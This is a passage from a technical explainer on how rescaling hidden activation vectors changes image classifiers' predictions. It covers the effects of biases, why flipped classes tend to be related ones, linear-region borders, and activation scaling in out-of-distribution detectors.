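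These experiments rescaled the input image, whereas Black and colleagues rescaled a hidden layer. The bias identity covers both cases, because *h* can be the image and *F* the whole network. But the biases of every layer affect a rescaled image, while only those of the later layers affect a rescaled hidden vector. In a network with biases, lowering an image's contrast also changes the direction of its hidden vectors, so the test doesn't isolate length as the cougar experiment did. Geng and colleagues also tried only multipliers below 1, and the cougar's class changed when its activations grew.

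The two ResNet50s may also differ in more than their biases, because Geng and colleagues removed the biases mainly by using Fixup, a way of setting a network's starting weights so that it can train without batch normalisation. The drop in accuracy of 1.55 percentage points at a multiplier of 1 is therefore hard to attribute to the biases alone. The explanation of the flat column still holds, because it applies to any homogeneous network.

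Training can make a network with biases less sensitive to scale. When Geng and colleagues included rescaled images in the training set, the networks with biases roughly matched the bias-free ones at multipliers from 0.25 to 0.01, but still did poorly at 0.001 and 0.0001.

Geng and colleagues argue that removing biases does little harm because of what they call directionality. A photograph and its low-contrast copies lie along one ray from the origin and should all get the same label, so a classifier that gives every point on a ray the same label loses nothing useful. It would fail at a task such as spotting underexposed photographs, where the label depends on scale. Bamberger and colleagues provide some theoretical support by showing that bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers, but not one, can approximate any continuous positively homogeneous function arbitrarily closely. In principle,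 then, a large enough bias-free network can handle any task in which the class scores are continuous and depend only on direction.

### Other ways to build scale-invariant networks

Tygert, Szlam and colleagues had earlier designed classifiers to be insensitive to scale in *Convolutional Networks and Learning Invariant to Homogeneous Multiplicative Scalings* (2015). They built convolutional networks whose output grows in proportion to their input, then added a final stage that divides the vector of scores by its length and picks the class whose target vector is nearest. On two small standard image collections and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, these classifiers were about as accurate as ones with the usual final stage, and often slightly better.

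More recently, researchers have pursued this property mainly in image denoising. A denoiser trained at one noise level often does badly at another, and a network whose output scales with its input tends to do better. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) removes all the biases from a compact modern convolutional network for this reason. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) compares the internal features of a scale-equivariant network with those of networks that lack the property. The scale-equivariant network's features stayed similar when the noise got stronger, while networks with LayerNorm or an exponential activation function produced very different features, as the argument about curved activation functions would suggest.

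In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) found a way to keep the biases. The usual approach allows only homogeneous operations in every layer, which excludes standard parts of transformers such as softmax attention and LayerNorm. Their method subtracts the image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs any network on the result, and then restores the original scale and mean. Rescaling the image doesn't change the network's input, so the biases do no harm. They trained a transformer-based denoiser at noise level 10 and tested it at level 90, where the ordinary version degraded badly and the wrapped version remained stable.

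If a network divided a hidden activation vector by its norm before passing it on, rescaling that vector could not change the predicted class, even if later layers had biases. A classifier would not need to restore the norm at the output, because a class label has no scale. However, the later layers would lose any information the norm carried.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) traces the problem to a bias term in a different kind of network, a stack of attention layers. It proves that such a stack scales its output with its input, and so keeps its predicted class, as long as rescaling doesn't change which parts of the input each layer attends to. In a small trained model that applied LayerNorm before each attention layer, the only source of error in this scaling was the bias in the step that first turns the input into vectors. Full transformers have a second source,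 the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The trained model reduced this error by making the attention outputs larger than the vectors it added them to.

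## Why is the new class often related to the old one?

Biases and batch normalisation explain why rescaling an activation vector can change the classification, but not why the cougar became a cheetah rather than something unrelated. Black and colleagues took the related labels as a reason to think the features-as-directions view is sensible. If an activation vector's direction encodes a picture's content, rescaling the vector should preserve much of that content, so a new label should still fit a similar picture. Otherwise, the new label could be unrelated to the old one.

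Related labels might also appear after changes that don't preserve direction. Cougars and cheetahs look alike, so a classifier gives them similar logits even without rescaling. Any change that pushes the cougar out of first place will then tend to replace it with a close competitor, usually another cat. If so, a switch from cougar to cheetah is evidence of how the network arranges its classes, but very little evidence about the effect of rescaling.

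### How the last layer arranges classes

If the last layer's weights and bias for cougar are *w*₁ and *b*₁, and those for cheetah are *w*₂ and *b*₂, the gap between their logits for an activation vector *h* is

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Classes that share features such as fur, whiskers and four legs need similar weights on those features, so their weight vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

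Suppose every class's weight vector has length 1, there are no biases, and *h* for a cougar photograph equals the cougar's weight vector. The cougar's weight vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the cheetah's and 0 with the teapot's. The logits are then 1 for cougar, 0.8 for cheetah and 0 for teapot.

If we add random noise to *h*, the cougar and cheetah logits move partly together because their weights are similar, so the gap between them changes less than it would if the weights were unrelated. We can account for this by dividing each gap by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, which gives the shortest distance that *h* must move to produce a tie. This distance is 0.2/0.63, or 0.32, for the cheetah and 1/1.41, or 0.71, for the teapot. If the noise in each entry of *h* has a standard deviation of 0.15, the cheetah overtakes the cougar in about 1.8% of draws,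 and a class like the teapot does so about once in 800,000 draws. Even if all 992 ImageNet classes that aren't wild cats were like the teapot, one of them would overtake the cougar only about once in 800 draws.

Rescaling this last vector also favours the cheetah. If the cheetah and the teapot each have a bias of 0.1, the cheetah overtakes the cougar when α falls to 0.5, while the teapot doesn't catch up until α falls to 0.1. Rescaling an earlier layer has a more complicated effect, because the vector's direction changes on the way to the output. But the vector that reaches the last layer has still moved away from the original, and it will usually cross the nearest class boundary first.

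### ImageNet's family tree

To check this in real networks, we need a way to decide which classes are related. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) reports that the 1,000 classes and all the categories above them form a graph with 1,860 nodes and 1,937 links. A tree with that many nodes would have 1,859 links, so some nodes have more than one parent.

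In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared WordNet with the last-layer weights of eight image classifiers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For each network, they linked the classes with the most similar weight vectors into a tree, then looked up how deep in WordNet each linked pair's closest shared ancestor lies. The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6, against about 8.5 for trees built from WordNet itself. On the golden retriever's path through WordNet, level 7 is "animal" and level 8 is "chordate". The averages therefore suggest that animal classes have weight vectors similar to those of other animals, but they are weaker evidence that the same holds within narrower groups such as cats. The published averages also don't include one for randomly paired classes.

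Some classes were linked for reasons other than biological kinship. One network linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and another linked toucans with green mambas, possibly because both have green markings.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows the same arrangement inside the original InceptionV1. The paper maps one activation vector from each of a million images, placing similar vectors close together, and labels each part of the map with the class its vectors most support. In a middle layer, lemons, oranges and figs share a region, and so do the heads of many kinds of mammal. Classes that share scenery also appear close together, such as "hippopotamus" and "starfish" in the watery part of the map. The map reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so its distances are only a rough guide to similarity.

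### Which classes networks confuse

If related classes are close competitors, ordinary mistakes should also be between related classes. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) tested this by sorting ImageNet's classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. A ResNet-50 chose the wrong class for 21% of validation images but the wrong group for only 2.3%, so about 89% of its mistakes stayed within the correct group, compared with about 41% for random groups of the same sizes. The groups are very broad, however, so this shows only that a misclassified animal is usually mistaken for another animal.

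Older studies looked at finer groups. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. They started from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, made the changes using one network, and collected 289,244 cases in which the altered image also fooled another. In 71% of the cases, the new class was among the five that the fooled network had ranked highest for the original photograph. The new class was also far more likely to belong to the same family than a random class would have been:

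| Family | Classes | New class in the same family | Expected for a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

These attacks don't keep the direction of a hidden activation vector fixed, yet about half of the altered cats still became other cats. So a cougar turning into a cheetah is roughly what we should expect even from a change unrelated to rescaling. The main weakness of this comparison is that the attacks search for changes that fool a network, and random changes might give different results.

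The pattern also appears in other older work. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) grouped ImageNet's classes using only a classifier's logits, and 58 of the 60 bird classes ended up in one branch. Dogsleds, snowmobiles and bobsleds formed their own branch, but in a part of the tree filled with living things. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) measured the distance up a class hierarchy to the nearest ancestor shared by the true and predicted classes. Newer networks made many fewer mistakes than older ones, but this distance had hardly changed.

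Directions can carry meaning, as the similar weight vectors for similar animals show. But those vectors belong to the last layer, while the argument from rescaling concerns the layer whose direction stayed fixed, which in some of the plots was inception3a, near the start of the network. Malashin and colleagues found that in a ResNet-50 the distances between classes matched WordNet less well in early layers than in late ones, and that linear probes on earlier layers were worse at telling the broad groups apart. If InceptionV1 is similar, the network forms the category "big cat" mostly after inception3a, and a related label tells us little about what the direction at inception3a means.

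### Disturbances that lead to unrelated classes

The competing explanation also has limits, because some disturbances lead to classes unrelated to the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and used WordNet to compare each new prediction with the original one. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the patches probably added evidence for a new class as well as removing evidence for the old one. A vision transformer that skipped the missing patches kept predicting related classes.

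Noise inside the network has given mixed results. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added random noise after every activation function of a ResNet-18, leaving the image and the weights unchanged. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It kept classifying a typical horse as a horse, but soon classified an unusual horse as a bird or an airplane. Ren and colleagues call these classes semantically related, though deer, another of the ten classes, is closer to horse than either.

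A second experiment more clearly supports the idea that noise moves predictions to the nearest competing class. The researchers deleted every picture of one class and gave its label to half the pictures of another, so that the network had two labels for the same kind of picture. Noise in the activations steadily moved predictions from one of these labels to the other. Noise in the pixels or the weights did not do so consistently, which suggests that the effect of noise depends on where it enters the network as well as how strong it is.

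So flips to related classes suggest that rescaling, at least in the published examples, acts more like a mild disturbance than like a grid of black squares. They are far from enough to show that the direction kept its meaning.

### Why strong shrinking leads to a default class

As α approaches zero, the network assigns every photograph the same class. That class depends only on the network's constants, so it need not be related to a photograph's original class.

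Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, give some idea of what these constants produce. They found that, on inputs unlike the training data, activations in the later layers tended to shrink and the output moved towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In small networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, the output they calculated for a late activation vector of all zeros was close to that guess.

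For a classifier trained on equally common classes, the best guess without seeing the input gives every class the same probability. If InceptionV1 does this at α = 0, its 1,000 logits are nearly equal, and small differences between them determine the default class. That class is then nearly arbitrary, and the network predicts it with little confidence.

Such defaults can be odd. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports how several ImageNet classifiers labelled 1,000 images of random noise. BN-Inception, a successor to InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, classified 99.3% of them as chain mail. VGG16 classified 98.9% as doormats, and DenseNet121 classified 93.6% as prayer rugs. Shrinking the activations may not produce these same classes, because noise isn't the same as an all-zero activation vector and its fine texture may really resemble chain mail.

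When the classification changes near α = 1, the new class should therefore often be related to the old one, but at very small α it should be the default class regardless of the image. Counting changes across all values of α together would make related classes look rarer than they are near α = 1.

### The comparison that would separate the explanations

Counting related flips is not enough, because both explanations predict them. A fair test needs at least two baselines.

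For the random baseline, researchers would rescale the activation vectors of several thousand test images at one layer by some α, say 1.5, and record which images change class. They would then add random noise to the original vectors at the same layer and adjust its strength until equally many images change class. The numbers should match because a stronger disturbance pushes images further from their original class, which could by itself make the new classes less related. Matching the length of the change instead would not make the two disturbances equally strong, since the network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In a layer that follows a ReLU, the noise should also leave no negative activations, since photographs never produce them there.

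The other baseline is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit before any change. If 60% of runners-up are related to the top class, and rescaling only swaps the two, then 60% of new classes will be related to the old ones whatever the activation's direction means. Researchers should report how often the new class was the runner-up and examine the other flips separately. Those flips are more informative because the closeness of the original logits explains them less well.

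If rescaling and noise changed the classification to a related class equally often, the relatedness would not be evidence that the rescaled direction had kept its meaning. A clearly higher rate under rescaling would support Black and colleagues' inference, and a lower rate would count against it. About 1,000 class changes from each method would be enough to distinguish a 60% rate from a 50% rate, since the difference would be about 4.5 times its standard error.

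WordNet can understate how closely two classes are related. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) lists near-identical classes that sit in different branches of WordNet, such as "missile" and "projectile", and estimates that such problems affect about 5% of the classes. Networks can also learn similarities other than kinship. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, point out that a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks should have a flamingo or a crane as its second choice, while one that relies on the grass behind them may choose a lion. Researchers could report a similarity score based on the network's own confusions alongside the WordNet score to catch such cases.

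Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Black and colleagues scaled noise vectors only to study the borders between linear regions. Among noise studies, the closest is by Ren and colleagues, who measured how much noise an image can take before its predicted class becomes unreliable. Their measure could help to match the number of flips, but they did not rescale activations. Jain and colleagues have a procedure for scoring how related a new prediction is to the old one. The test would need only a trained classifier and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, both easy to obtain.

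## Do the borders between linear regions predict where the class changes?

Rescaling an activation vector by a factor α switches later neurons on or off at values of α set by the network's weights and biases. Black and colleagues hoped to use these switching points to find how far a direction keeps its meaning. They predicted that the class would tend to change where many switching points lie close together. In the examples they plotted, this prediction seemed to hold when they shrank the activations but not when they stretched them.

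### Linear regions and spline codes

The made-up network whose classification changed from cougar to cheetah has two hidden neurons. Neuron *u* is on when *h*₁ is above 0, and neuron *v* is on when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 4. On a graph with *h*₁ across and *h*₂ up, the boundary of each condition is a straight line, and the two lines divide the plane into four pieces. Each piece is a linear region, or polytope, which is a set of activation vectors that turn on the same later neurons. A region's spline code lists the neurons in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

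| Spline code (*u*, *v*) | Where | Cougar logit | Cheetah logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | *h*₁ > 0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ < 4 | *h*₁ | 0.5*h*₁ |
| 11 | *h*₁ > 0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 4 | *h*₁ | 2.5*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − 8 |
| 01 | *h*₁ < 0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 4 | 0 | 2*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − 8 |
| 00 | *h*₁ < 0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ < 4 | 0 | 0 |

Within a region, each ReLU either passes its input on for every vector or returns zero for every vector, so the rest of the network reduces to a single affine map, with logits *Vh* + *a*. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the formula for this map. The matrix *V* is the product of the later layers' weight matrices, with the row of every switched-off neuron set to zero. The vector *a* is the sum of the biases, each carried forward through the layers that follow it.

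Batch normalisation with stored averages fits this scheme because it is also affine. Max pooling adds its own borders, where a different number in a patch becomes the largest, and a spline code built from ReLUs doesn't record them. InceptionV1 uses max pooling, so its spline codes don't fully determine the affine map.

In a deep network, a later neuron's border can bend, but Hanin and Rolnick show that it bends only where it meets an earlier neuron's border. The regions are still convex, so a straight path that leaves a region never returns to it.

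### Neighbouring regions

Crossing a border normally switches one neuron and changes one digit of the spline code. The logits change at a different rate on each side of the border, but they don't jump there, because a ReLU's output is zero when it switches. Black and colleagues argue that neighbouring regions therefore apply similar maps, unless the neuron that switched has unusually large weights. They expect the difference between two regions' maps to grow with the number of digits that differ between their codes (the Hamming distance).

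Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a linear region of a fully connected ReLU network has at most 2*d* neighbours on average, where *d* is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width or depth. If this also held for InceptionV1, a region at the input to inception3a would have at most 301,056 neighbours on average. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

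The class changes where the top two logits tie, which usually happens inside a region. Crossing a border does not by itself change the class, because the logits are continuous. In the cougar example, neuron *v* switches at α = 4/3, but the class changes only at α = 1.6.

The class can change within a single linear region. Scaling the hidden vector *h* by α gives logits α*Vh* + *a*, and two of them can cross as α changes, as in any affine network. With 1,000 classes, the top class could in principle change up to 999 times without the vector leaving its region. Black and colleagues expected directions to be scale-invariant within each region, which would be true if the constants *a* were zero.

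### How many borders a ray crosses

A vector that grows from the origin crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one unbounded region, because a network has finitely many regions and the vector can't enter any of them twice. Hein and colleagues proved this and used it to show that, for almost every direction, the softmax probability of some class approaches 100% as the vector grows, provided that no two classes have identical rows in *V*.

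They were worried about classifiers that are confident about inputs unlike their training data. They noted that real images can't be arbitrarily far from that data, because pixel values have a maximum. A researcher can multiply hidden activations without any such limit, so the network can become nearly 100% confident in whatever class the stretched vector ends up in.

The path usually crosses far fewer borders than the architecture allows. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a straight line through the input space of a fully connected ReLU network crosses at most (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)… regions, where *n*ᵢ is the width of hidden layer *i*. For three layers of 32 neurons, the limit is 33³, or 35,937.

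Hanin and Rolnick had trained a network of this shape on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They counted the regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a randomly chosen digit. The average count per line stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, throughout training. When they gave some digits random labels, so that the network had to memorise them, the count rose only slightly.

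Rescaling by a positive α covers only the part of the line on one side of the origin. If the borders fall evenly on the two sides, a rescaled digit in this network would cross about 48 of them. In InceptionV1, the layer inception3a alone outputs 200,704 numbers per image (256 at each of 28 × 28 positions), so if the same rule held there, a ray would cross something like 100,000 borders or more. The class could change only a few times along such a ray, so almost none of the borders would mark a class change. Only the density of borders could plausibly help predict where the class changes.

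### The prediction and its test

Black and colleagues reasoned that a vector that crosses many borders ends up in a region with a very different linear map, and so probably has a different meaning. The class should therefore tend to change where borders are dense. If it does, the borders would mark out each direction's distribution of validity, the range over which it keeps its meaning.

To measure border density between two points, they divided the Hamming distance between the points' spline codes by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the points. For example, if the codes are 10110 and 10011 and the points are 4 units apart, two digits differ, so the density is 0.5 borders per unit. This method misses a neuron that switches on and then off again between the points. In the experiment that rotated one image's activations towards another's, they estimated the density at each position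 from 150 random points around it.

Black and colleagues tested the prediction by rescaling activations at inception3a. The density of borders peaked about halfway to the origin, but many class changes happened far from the origin, where borders were sparse. The researchers therefore called the prediction only partially supported, and concluded that dense borders mark just the inner edge of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

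Even at the inner edge, the evidence that the borders predict the class change is weaker than it looks. Nearly every photograph has to change class between α = 0 and α = 1, and the density peak lies in the same interval, so the two would be close even if they were unrelated. The evidence would be stronger if photographs whose density peaks at a larger α also changed class at a larger α, but plots of two photographs can't show that.

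### Why the borders form a shell

Black and colleagues weren't sure why a shell of dense borders surrounds the origin, even in random directions. They suspected it had to do with high-dimensional geometry, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. But that is true of a ball of any radius, so it doesn't explain why the shell lies at a particular distance. It also doesn't explain why their untrained network, which had just as many dimensions, had no peak in border density.

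The switching formula, α = −*b*/*s* for a neuron with weighted sum *s* and bias *b*, gives a simpler explanation. A neuron switches very close to the origin only if its bias is tiny compared with its sum, and very far out only if its sum is tiny compared with its bias. Most neurons meet neither condition, so the switching points cluster in between.

A rough model predicts the bunching in about the right place. It assumes that batch normalisation sets each neuron's threshold at its average weighted sum, and that the sums for one photograph follow a bell curve around those averages. If the curve's standard deviation equals the average, the switching points are densest at α = 0.5. If it is half the average, they are densest at about 0.73, and if it is twice the average, at about 0.30. The peak always lies between the vector and the origin in this model. The model covers only one layer and ignores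 the learned shift β, so its agreement with the observed halfway point may be a coincidence.

The same reasoning may explain the untrained network's result. If the network had PyTorch's default starting values, the constants in its batch normalisation layers were all zero. Every threshold was then zero, and every border ran through the origin. Rescaling a vector would never move it across a border, so there would be no shell.

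### Class changes where borders are sparse

Black and colleagues explain well why borders become sparser with distance. Borders that start near the origin and extend to infinity become closer to parallel with the ray, so the vector crosses fewer of them. By the formula, a neuron switches beyond α = 10 only if its weighted sum is less than a tenth the size of its bias.

Their explanation of the class changes out there is less convincing. They suggest that long activation vectors may move large distances more easily when the transformations they undergo are small. But moving a long way doesn't change the class if all the logits grow in proportion. Within a region, only the constants *a* can make the logits grow out of proportion, and they can do so with no border nearby.

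It also means that class changes far out are predictable, but from the affine map and not from the density of borders. Suppose that within one region the leading class has logit α*p*₁ + *a*₁ and a rival has logit α*p*₂ + *a*₂. The two tie at

α = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

For the cougar network in region 11, the formula gives the tie at 1.6. It holds as long as the vector stays in the region, so it is most useful where borders are sparse.

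### Borders between photographs of different classes

Black and colleagues also predicted that more borders would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. One of their reasons was that ReLUs have to suppress the interference between features in superposition, so borders should run between those features' directions.

They measured the density of region borders between pairs of activation vectors and divided it by the average over all pairs. In the trained network, but not in an untrained one, it was lower for pairs from the same class (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The t-value measures how unlikely the difference is to be due to chance, and the difference was small enough that they had to start the vertical axis at 80% to show it clearly. If many pairs shared an image, the pairs were not independent and the t-value overstates the certainty. The difference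 was larger in layers closer to the output, which they expected because the features there reveal more about the class.

The rotation experiment also gave weak evidence that the borders are linked to class changes. The density of borders was highest in the middle of the path, where the class changed most often, and the researchers called this tentative evidence. Averaged over 200 pairs of images, the density rose around the middle in early layers but fell there in later ones.

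These results concern moving from one image's activations to another's, which mostly changes their direction. They don't test whether borders also mark class changes along a ray. They may help explain why the outer part of a ray has few borders, since separating classes at lengths that no photograph produces would do little to reduce the training loss.

### Counting regions exactly

Density estimates rely on sampling, but newer tools can list every region in a limited area. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from one point and uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, to find which neurons' borders cut through the area. It then crosses each border into the neighbouring region until it finds no new regions, and repeats this inside each region for the next layer.

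The number of regions grows quickly with dimension. A single layer of 64 neurons, trained on random data, produced 742 regions in a square and 2,149,855 in a five-dimensional cube. Networks with skip connections had more regions than the same networks without them, 21,263 against 7,026 in the largest comparison. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limits the method to fairly small problems, and the 150,528 dimensions at inception3a are far too many for it.

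Counting borders exactly takes much less computation along a ray, because a ray has only one dimension. Qi and colleagues give a procedure for straight lines through fully connected networks. Every neuron's input changes at a constant rate within each piece of the line, so they can solve for the point where the input reaches the neuron's threshold and split the piece there, one layer at a time. On a ray from the origin, the procedure would give every border exactly, and the logits on each piece would give every class change. The exact borders could replace the sampled density in Black and colleagues' plots, though the procedure would also have to handle max pooling for InceptionV1.

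Exact counts of linear regions do show a link to class boundaries, but only for a network as a whole. When Qi and colleagues gave small networks more randomly labelled points to memorise, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, they often also failed to form usable boundaries between the classes. Hanin and Rolnick had seen something similar. In their networks, the number of regions rose slightly as memorisation got harder, until the task became too hard and training failed.

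*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) counted 9,232 regions in a classifier trained on a toy dataset and 3,602 in a network of the same size trained by self-distillation, a method that uses no labels. The paper raises the possibility of a more local link, in which a dense partition makes a network less stable because a small change to an input can carry it across several regions. This is close to Black and colleagues' reasoning and has the same gap, since crossing several borders may change the output very little.

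### Regions in language models

Most language models use smooth activation functions, so their regions have blurred edges. Researchers can still count the gates, internal numbers that control how much of a signal passes through, that change sign. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved the activations after the first layer, at the last word of the prompt, from one prompt's values toward another's and measured how far the model's final activations moved.

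When the two prompts called for different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Yet hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had changed sign between the two ends. Janiak and colleagues concluded that language models have "stable regions" much larger than polytopes. The jumps didn't appear in models with random weights, and they became sharper with training and in larger models.

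Their result is evidence against treating each border as important, but dense borders could still matter. They compared the gates only at the two ends of the path, so the sign changes could have been spread evenly along it or bunched at the jump. They describe their evidence about the size of stable regions as indirect, and report that Gemma, Google's family of open models, was an exception to the pattern. The path also changed the direction of the activations while keeping their length roughly constant, whereas rescaling changes their length and keeps their direction.

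A language model's last layer gives a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) define a token's concept as its cell, the set of final activation vectors for which that token has the highest logit. They show that these cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point in space to the nearest of a set of centres, after adjusting the distances for each centre's weight. Token *j*, with weight vector *W*ⱼ and bias *b*ⱼ, has its centre at *W*ⱼ/2, and that centre's weight is *b*ⱼ + ‖*W*ⱼ‖²/4, where ‖*W*ⱼ‖ is the norm of *W*ⱼ.

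They add that most current language models have no biases in this layer. Without biases, each cell is a cone with its tip at the origin, so rescaling the final activation vector can't move it into another token's cell.

For earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger pass an activation vector through the rest of the model while blocking information from all other tokens, and label the vector's linear region with the token the model outputs. They tested this on prompts with misleading openings, such as one that describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks which city contains the Louvre. The small model Phi-2 almost never answered correctly. Their method, applied to its layer 20 activations, gave the right city for 56% of the prompts about Paris, 31% for London and 49% for Berlin. Patchscopes, another method, gave 55%, 25% and 13%.

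These results support interpreting an activation by what the rest of the model would do with it. They provide little evidence about borders, because the method never counts or locates them. The labels also describe individual vectors more than regions, since a boundary between two tokens can run through the middle of a linear region, as the boundary between cougar and cheetah does. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tried to steer a model by moving its activations from one region to another.

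## Does the same happen in other image classifiers and in language models?

Black and colleagues tested one network, and most of the evidence about others comes from researchers who rescaled activations for other purposes. Since 2022, people who build detectors for unfamiliar images have been scaling up the last activation vector of ordinary classifiers, and in 2026 several groups compared direction and norm in language models. How much rescaling matters depends heavily on which layer a researcher rescales and on how the later layers normalise their inputs.

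### Stretching the last activation vector

Rescaling a classifier's last activation vector can change the predicted class only if the final layer has biases. Suppose the leading class beats a rival by *s* in the weighted sums and by *d* in the biases, for a total lead of *s* + *d*. Rescaling the vector by α changes the lead to α*s* + *d*. When α is above 1, the lead can become negative only if *s* is negative, which means the class was ahead only because of its bias.

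Some out-of-distribution detectors rely on the effect of rescaling activations. These detectors flag inputs unlike a network's training data, such as a photograph of a plant that belongs to none of the classes. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) presented one called ASH in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its best-known version, ASH-S, sets all but the largest activations in the last activation vector to zero, often keeping only the top 10%. It then multiplies the remaining activations by e^(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ is the sum of the activations before the pruning and *s*₂ the sum after it. The network computes its logits from the edited vector. The detector then computes the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials and tends to be higher for images like the training data.

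On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the detector's threshold let through 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the detector also let through 58.4% of unfamiliar images without editing the activations, and 22.8% with ASH-S. Pruning without stretching let through 50.3%, so most of the improvement came from the stretch.

The two versions differ only in the stretch, which multiplies the pruned vectors by at least e, or about 2.7, because *s*₁ can't be smaller than *s*₂ when no activation is negative. They had the same classification accuracy on ImageNet at every pruning level, so the stretch didn't change accuracy.

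Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, dropped the pruning altogether. Their method, SCALE, is a pure rescaling:

logits = *W*(e^*r* · *a*) + *b*, with *r* = *Q*/*Q*ₚ.

Here *a* is the last activation vector, *Q* is the sum of all its entries, and *Q*ₚ is the sum of the entries above a chosen percentile. If the activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and *Q*ₚ sums the top half, then *r* = 10/7, or about 1.43, and the vector grows by a factor of about 4.2. The ratio is larger when the activation is spread over many neurons and smaller when it is concentrated in a few. Xu and colleagues found that it is usually larger for familiar images, so their activations are scaled up more, which widens the gap between their energy scores and those of unfamiliar images.

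Xu and colleagues write that SCALE preserves the order of the logits and so doesn't reduce accuracy. Their formula keeps the bias *b*, so this is exactly true only if all the classes have the same bias. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explicitly assume a bias of zero before concluding that scaling doesn't change the predicted class. Judging by the ASH results, the approximation seems good in practice, though accuracy doesn't reflect changes from one wrong class to another.

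### Activations that can be negative

SCALE and ASH-S worked less well on newer networks. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced one cause to networks that don't apply ReLU in their last hidden layer. Of ten leading ImageNet models they list, eight use GELU or a similar function, which allows negative activations. Positive and negative activations then cancel in the sums. For the activations 3, −1, −4 and −4, *Q* is −6. If the percentile cutoff keeps only the largest activation, *Q*ₚ is 3, so *r* is −2 and the scaling shrinks the vector to about 14% of its length instead of stretching it.

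The scores in the table show the effect on detection. Each is the chance, in per cent, that a familiar image gets a higher energy score than an unfamiliar one, so 50 is no better than random guessing.

| Network | No editing | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ReLU) | 84.0 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 83.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
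| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 72.4 | 22.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

Guglielmo and Masana's replacement, RAS, sorts the activations by size and gives each one the average value that activations of that rank have on familiar images. This changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so it isn't a rescaling, but they report that accuracy held up. Kim and colleagues kept the rescaling but computed the ratio from absolute values, which makes it at least 1 again. They report better detection than with the original SCALE on networks with negative activations.

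Guglielmo and Masana's result is about detection, but it is also relevant to the predicted class. The factor e^*r* is positive even when *r* is negative, so SCALE never reverses a vector. But a factor of 0.14 shrinks the vector, giving the final layer's biases about seven times their usual weight relative to the activations, so the argument that a stretched vector should keep its class no longer applies.

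### A small network on handwritten digits

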